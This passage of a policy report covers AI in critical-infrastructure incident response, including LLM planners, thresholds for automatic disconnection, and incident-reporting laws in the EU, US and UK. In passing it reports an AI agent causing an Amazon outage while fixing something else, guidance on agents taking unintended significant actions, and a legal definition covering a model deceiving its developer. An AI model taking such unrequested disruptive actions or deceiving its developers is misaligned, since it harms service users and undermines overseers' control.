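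Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on measures of quality, although the study covered only six doctors. Colonoscopy is also an imperfect analogy for incident response, because doctors perform it routinely, while an operator might diagnose a serious fault once in several years. Operators may already get too little practice, and AI could take away some of it.

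### AI that plans the response

Researchers are also testing AI that plans a response to a cyberattack itself. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a planner that works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the description of the incident and estimates how far recovery has got.
2. It proposes several possible actions, such as isolating a server.
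3. It predicts how much longer recovery would take after each action.
4. The planner discards actions that bring recovery no closer, which the paper calls hallucinated, and repeats the process.

The same model proposes the actions and predicts their results, so one misunderstanding of the network can spoil both. The planner in Hammar and Alpcan's *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) holds back when its proposals and predictions are inconsistent, and its actions are tested in a digital twin, a software copy of the real system. On four public datasets, the planner cut recovery times by up to 30 per cent compared with leading general-purpose models. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) predicts which alerts should come next and revises its theory of the attack if different ones arrive.

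Recovery time is an incomplete measure for a utility. Suppose a planner isolates the server that connects the control room to the pumps. This may be the fastest way to remove an intruder, so the plan scores well, but the operators can no longer see the water level. An action that interrupts the supply would not count as hallucinated either, as long as it brought recovery closer. A better test would lower a plan's score for every hour of service lost because of the response. The Financial Times reported that an AI agent caused the Amazon outage while trying to fix something else.

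Air traffic control has a stricter kind of test, although no system there yet makes controllers' decisions for them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through a version of the UK air traffic service's trainee course. Instructors watch each agent handle three unseen half-hour exercises and grade its safety, control, planning and coordination. An agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass, so efficient routing can't compensate for poor safety. The course doesn't yet test agents on radio communication with pilots or on human factors.

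### When disconnecting is dangerous

Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) argued both for and against letting language models automate incident response. The main argument for automatic containment is speed, because an attacker using AI may need only hours and a small utility may have nobody on duty at night.

The main argument against automatic disconnection is that a needless one can cause the disruption an attacker wants. In Amazu and colleagues' tank scenarios, a shutdown counted as the second-worst outcome, after an implosion. An attacker who learned what triggers the automatic response could also set it off.

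A simple rule compares the two risks. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is a real attack, *C* the harm from a needless disconnection, and *H* the net harm avoided in a real attack by disconnecting immediately instead of waiting for a person. Automatic disconnection is worthwhile if

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Disconnecting an office laptop needlessly might waste one hour of work, while disconnecting it during a real attack might save 99, so the system should act on any alert with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. For an unattended pumping station, suppose that a needless stop interrupts the water supply for four hours and waiting until morning during an attack interrupts it for twelve. The threshold for acting is then 25 per cent. If an operator can respond within ten minutes, waiting might interrupt the supply for only one hour, which raises the threshold to 80 per cent.

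The case for automation is therefore stronger where nobody is watching. But a needless stop is also more harmful at an unstaffed station, because nobody is there to restart the pump after a false alarm. The owner can reduce this problem by choosing a milder response, such as blocking remote access while the pump keeps running on its local controller. This does much less harm than stopping the pump, so the system can do it on weaker evidence. It may not stop an intruder who has already changed the controller's program, and a person could then decide whether to shut the station down.

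According to Carvell and colleagues, trainee air traffic controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft safely apart even if the controller says nothing more. A utility could apply the same principle to automatic containment by allowing only actions that leave its equipment safe until someone arrives. Engineers would have to test this at each site, because some equipment cannot run for long without the network that containment would cut off.

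## Official guidance and law on incident response and traceability

Infrastructure owners who let AI advise their operators, or act for them, get plenty of official advice about incidents but few binding rules. Most of these rules are aimed at attacks or at the developers of the largest AI models. If an ordinary AI controller fails without an attack, its owner may not have to tell anyone that AI was involved.

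### Advice for operators and developers

The most specific advice for plants comes from the US and Australian cyber agencies, which published principles on AI in operational technology (OT) with partners in December 2025. The agencies advise owners to learn AI's particular risks, decide whether each use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways for systems to fail safely. The principles are not legally binding.

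NIST is still working out what to add to its general guide to incident response. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two workstreams. One will update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The other will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on harm to national security and public safety.

This division makes sense for the people writing the guides, but a night operator often cannot tell at first which kind of incident it is. Advice for the first hour should therefore be the same for both kinds: put the equipment in a safe state, save the records and call the supplier.

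More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on the subject in May 2026. The resulting report, IR 8621, came out in November and summarizes participants' views on current practice and its gaps, but doesn't give utilities a procedure to follow. NIST lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among its future work. Clarifying responsibilities may matter most to a utility, because the utility has the plant's readings, the supplier has the model, and neither can investigate properly without the other.

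In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for preparing for and handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test advanced AI. CISA's advice to rehearse a response and approve containment steps beforehand is more useful to utilities worried about attackers.

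There is little evidence on whether any of this guidance shortens outages. NIST could test this fairly cheaply before it finishes its update by giving a draft to half of a group of utilities and running the same simulated failure at all of them. It could then compare how long the two halves take to restore service and whether they keep the evidence needed to trace the failure.

### Who must report what

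Reporting laws are more demanding, though several have yet to take effect. The table leaves out many exceptions.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Essential and important organisations, including energy, water, transport and health | Significant incidents | National response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Applies through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |
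| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties planned for August 2026, with a delay to as late as December 2027 proposed |
| US CIRCIA | Covered infrastructure organisations | Qualifying cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Final rule under White House review at last report |
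| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential services, data centres, and certain IT and digital service providers | Significant incidents | Regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Not yet law |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
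| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents | New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025, and the rule went to the White House a year later. On 10 November 2026 it was still there, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

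Britain's Bill is closer to becoming law. The House of Lords is due to consider the Commons' latest changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately interrupting a service. An owner who found an intruder before the pumps stopped might then have to report the intrusion, which would help fill the gap in records of near misses.

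Under most of the infrastructure laws, the reporting deadline runs from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred. If an intruder stays hidden for four months, the victim therefore misses no deadline during that time. The laws can speed up reporting, but they cannot make an owner with no monitoring detect an incident sooner.

### A substation shuts down by mistake

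Suppose an electricity company lets an AI controller operate the switches at a substation to stop cables from overheating. One evening a temperature sensor gives a false reading, the controller treats it as an overload, and 30,000 customers lose power. Staff restore power by hand after three hours. No intruder was involved, and nobody yet knows why the controller acted on one sensor's reading when the others looked normal.

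If the company is in the EU, it probably has to report the outage under NIS2, because the directive covers service disruptions whether or not they were deliberate. Within 24 hours, the company must say whether it suspects a malicious act. It must then send a fuller notice and, normally within a month of that, a final report giving the likely root cause. A month may be enough to explain a failure at a single substation, though the Iberian blackout took eleven months to explain.

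The company could still name a faulty temperature sensor as the root cause and leave out the most useful fact, which is that the controller acts on a single bad reading. The sensor is a true root cause, since a working one would have prevented the outage. But the controller's behavior is also a root cause, and replacing the sensor would not fix it. A regulator who read only about the sensor would have no reason to warn other companies that use the same controller.

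The AI Act might not fill this gap even once its high-risk rules apply. They cover AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such a component as one that protects the infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the system to function, so the rules might cover a controller that protects cables but not one that does the substation's routine switching. The disruption also has to be "serious and irreversible" to trigger the two-day deadline, and staff reversed this one in three hours. The company could argue that the disruption was not a serious incident, unless it badly damaged property or harmed someone's health.

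In the United States, CIRCIA would probably not apply, because it covers events that jeopardise a computer system "without lawful authority" and the company had authorised its controller to operate the switches. The Department of Energy also collects reports of major power disturbances, including accidental ones, but one of its main thresholds is 50,000 customers without power for an hour. An outage affecting 30,000 would not meet that threshold.

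CISA's voluntary form would not fit well either when a controller takes an action it has permission to take, but at the wrong time. According to Mascellino, users of the new version report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. These are sensible categories for an attack, but none of them describes this kind of failure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would almost certainly not apply to a substation controller. They regulate developers of frontier models, and the controller is more likely to use a small predictive model. Even if it used a frontier model, its failure would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, or on a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The amended RAISE Act is similar.

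These gaps matter because a flaw shared by many companies can look like an isolated fault to each of them. If 40 companies use the same controller and it makes this mistake about once every two years at each, there will be about 20 such outages a year, or one every 18 days. Each company would see only one every two years or so and might reasonably blame the sensor. An agency that received every report, with the controller named in each, should notice the pattern within a couple of months.

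### Should the form mention AI?

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), a transcript of a debate among British MPs in February 2026, includes amendments tabled by the MP Iqbal Mohamed. These would have required organisations to describe any machine-learning system involved in an incident and say whether it had failed in a way not seen before in their sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. The UK's response team would have passed technical information to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

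Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, declined to accept the amendments. He said that the Bill did not single out any risk factor for reporting, and that starting with AI would place an "undue priority" on one source of risk. The amendments were dropped without a vote.

Narayan had a point, because a form with a separate page for every fashionable technology would soon be useless. But a regulator could ask a neutral question instead, such as whether a person or an automated system took the action that interrupted the service. This would take a minute to answer and would cover both the substation's controller and a conventional program with a bad rule. It would miss some AI contributions, such as bad advice that an operator followed, so a second question about advice from software might be worthwhile.

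By October the government had moved somewhat closer to Mohamed's position. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to understand AI incidents well enough to share the lessons. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, including how to establish quickly what has gone wrong.

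It is also unclear how far the duties should reach up the supply chain. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to the Bill's definition of a digital service, to find out whether it already covered large language models and chatbots. If a supplier ran the controller's model on its own servers, a duty on the supplier could make available the evidence that the electricity company lacks.

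### Rules for keeping evidence

A duty to report a root cause is of little use if the records are gone, and the AI Act has the most direct rules on preserving them. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule could prevent a loss like the one at the smaller Polish heating plant, which reset its controllers, but it covers only the AI system, so it would not have protected an ordinary controller's memory.

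CISA's draft CIRCIA rule would require organisations to keep logs, technical evidence and communications about a reported incident for two years, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Two years is long enough for almost any investigation, but the rule would cover only records that exist when an organisation reports. An owner whose fifteen-year-old controller keeps no log could comply fully and still have no record of what the controller did. For many plants, requiring a basic recorder on critical equipment would improve traceability more than a longer retention period.

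### Have reporting laws worked?

Reporting laws have clearly added to what is known about infrastructure failures. European telecoms companies must report major outages whatever the cause, so ENISA can show that system failures outnumber attacks several times over. It could not have learned this from reports of cyberattacks alone.

It is much harder to tell whether reporting reduces harm. Christopher's comparison of regulated sites with others was too small to answer the question. Incident counts are also a misleading measure, because a new duty to report will raise them even if nothing else changes.

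NIS2 allows a better test because some EU countries passed their national laws later than others. Researchers could compare how long outages lasted in countries that passed their laws early and late, before and after each law took effect. They would need outage data from a source other than the new reports, such as regulators' records of lost supply. A few very large outages could still distort the comparison, so the length of a typical outage would be a more useful measure than the total.

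### When the first report is wrong

Critics of short deadlines say that a company may know almost nothing after 24 hours. Cloudflare would have had a full explanation by then, but Microsoft's preliminary report took three days. An early guess can also do damage, as in the Illinois pump case, when a state intelligence centre reported a Russian intrusion that had never happened.

Defenders reply that the laws require little information at first. Under the UK Bill, the initial notice would contain basic information about the organisation, the service and the incident, and the fuller report would add consequences and other details where the company knows them. Poireault writes that CIRCIA also shields reports from freedom of information requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions, though it does not shield the underlying incident. A company that guesses wrong in good faith should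 therefore have less to fear from admitting it later.

Even a mistaken report can be valuable. The smaller Polish heating plant blamed its contractors for the stoppage, but its report still gave CERT Polska the chance to connect the stoppage with that day's other attacks. If the plant had waited until it was sure of the cause, it might never have reported anything. The Illinois mistake caused harm because people treated an unchecked report as a finding. Labeling early reports as provisional and keeping them confidential is a better remedy than waiting to report.

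Customers may mistake a real incident warning for phishing. The UK Bill would require data centres and certain technology companies to tell customers who are likely to have been affected by an incident. Such a warning may tell people to change a password or check their account, as a phishing email would. Business Quarter cites research by the email company Exclaimer in which 46 per cent of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer has a commercial interest in the subject, but its advice to agree on trusted channels in advance is sound and costs little. A utility could publish a number that customers can ring to check a warning, similar to a call-back check for staff.

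### Paperwork during an emergency

Utilities also object that they would have to fill in forms while trying to restore power. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

Suppose that a company must report to four agencies on the first day of an incident, and each report takes three hours of staff time. If ten people are working twelve-hour shifts, the reports take up 12 of their 120 hours, or 10 per cent. At a utility with two people, they take up half. A single form accepted by all four agencies would reduce that half to an eighth of the two people's hours.

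Supporters of CIRCIA say it will simplify reporting. The Act set up a council to harmonise federal reporting, and *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. These are only promises so far. If the US rule arrives before the other agencies agree to accept its form, utilities will have one more report to write during an emergency, as critics have warned.

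Incident reporting is easier to justify if someone reads the reports and sends back useful warnings. CISA's new form describes attackers' behaviour in standard terms so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. CISA needs analysts to do this, and in September *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was hiring on a large scale while it finished the CIRCIA rule. Poireault quotes an estimate that CIRCIA could cover about 316,000 organisations. If only 1% of them reported an incident each year, CISA would receive more than 3,000 reports, or about 60 a week.

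### Utilities with few staff

A small utility may be unable to comply even if the form is reasonable. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, lists resource disparities among its findings. SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline* indicates that larger organisations may struggle too.

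Lawmakers can exempt small organisations from incident reporting. CISA's draft rule does this for companies below the federal small-business threshold, unless they fall into categories covered by other criteria, such as hospitals and communications providers. An exemption spares small organisations' staff the paperwork, but it leaves the government knowing least about the utilities that are probably least able to diagnose a failure themselves. It would be better to let them report in a five-minute phone call and have the agency fill in the form. The agency could also offer help on the call, which would give small utilities a reason to ring.

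Martin (2026) reports, in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, that a House of Lords committee wants British ministers to extend cybersecurity regulation to more organisations and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. The committee thinks the Bill falls short of the security standards the country needs. Without those resources, extending regulation would mostly produce reports that no one reads.

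### Proposals for building in resilience

Two American proposals from late 2026 would go beyond reporting. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that owners should make AI resilient before they depend on it. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, then spent decades coping with the resulting cyber threats. They expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails, and think reversing course will soon be very expensive.

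The comparison supports acting early, but few utilities in the 1990s could have predicted which precautions they would need, and detailed rules for today's AI models might be out of date within a year. The safest measures to adopt now are those that would help however the technology develops, such as manual controls, independent logs and staff who practise working without the AI.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and telecoms. This could make a blackout harder to end. If a grid company relies on an AI tool in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power, a failure of the local telecoms network could cut off the tool when the company needs it. A paper plan, or a simpler program on a computer with its own power supply, would avoid this dependence.

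The OT Cyber Coalition has made 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration on improving basic cybersecurity, using AI to defend OT, and resilience when services are disrupted. The coalition has a commercial interest because its founding members include Claroty, Nozomi Networks and Honeywell, which sell security products for industrial systems. Public money for monitoring or AI defences would probably increase their sales.

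The recommendations may still be right, since many plants do lack monitoring, but the interest is a reason to look carefully at what the government would be buying. Congress could tie funding to results that a utility can demonstrate in an exercise, such as running its pumps by hand for twelve hours or recovering a controller's logs before restarting it. Each utility could then buy a monitoring system or hire more technicians, depending on what it needed to meet the target.
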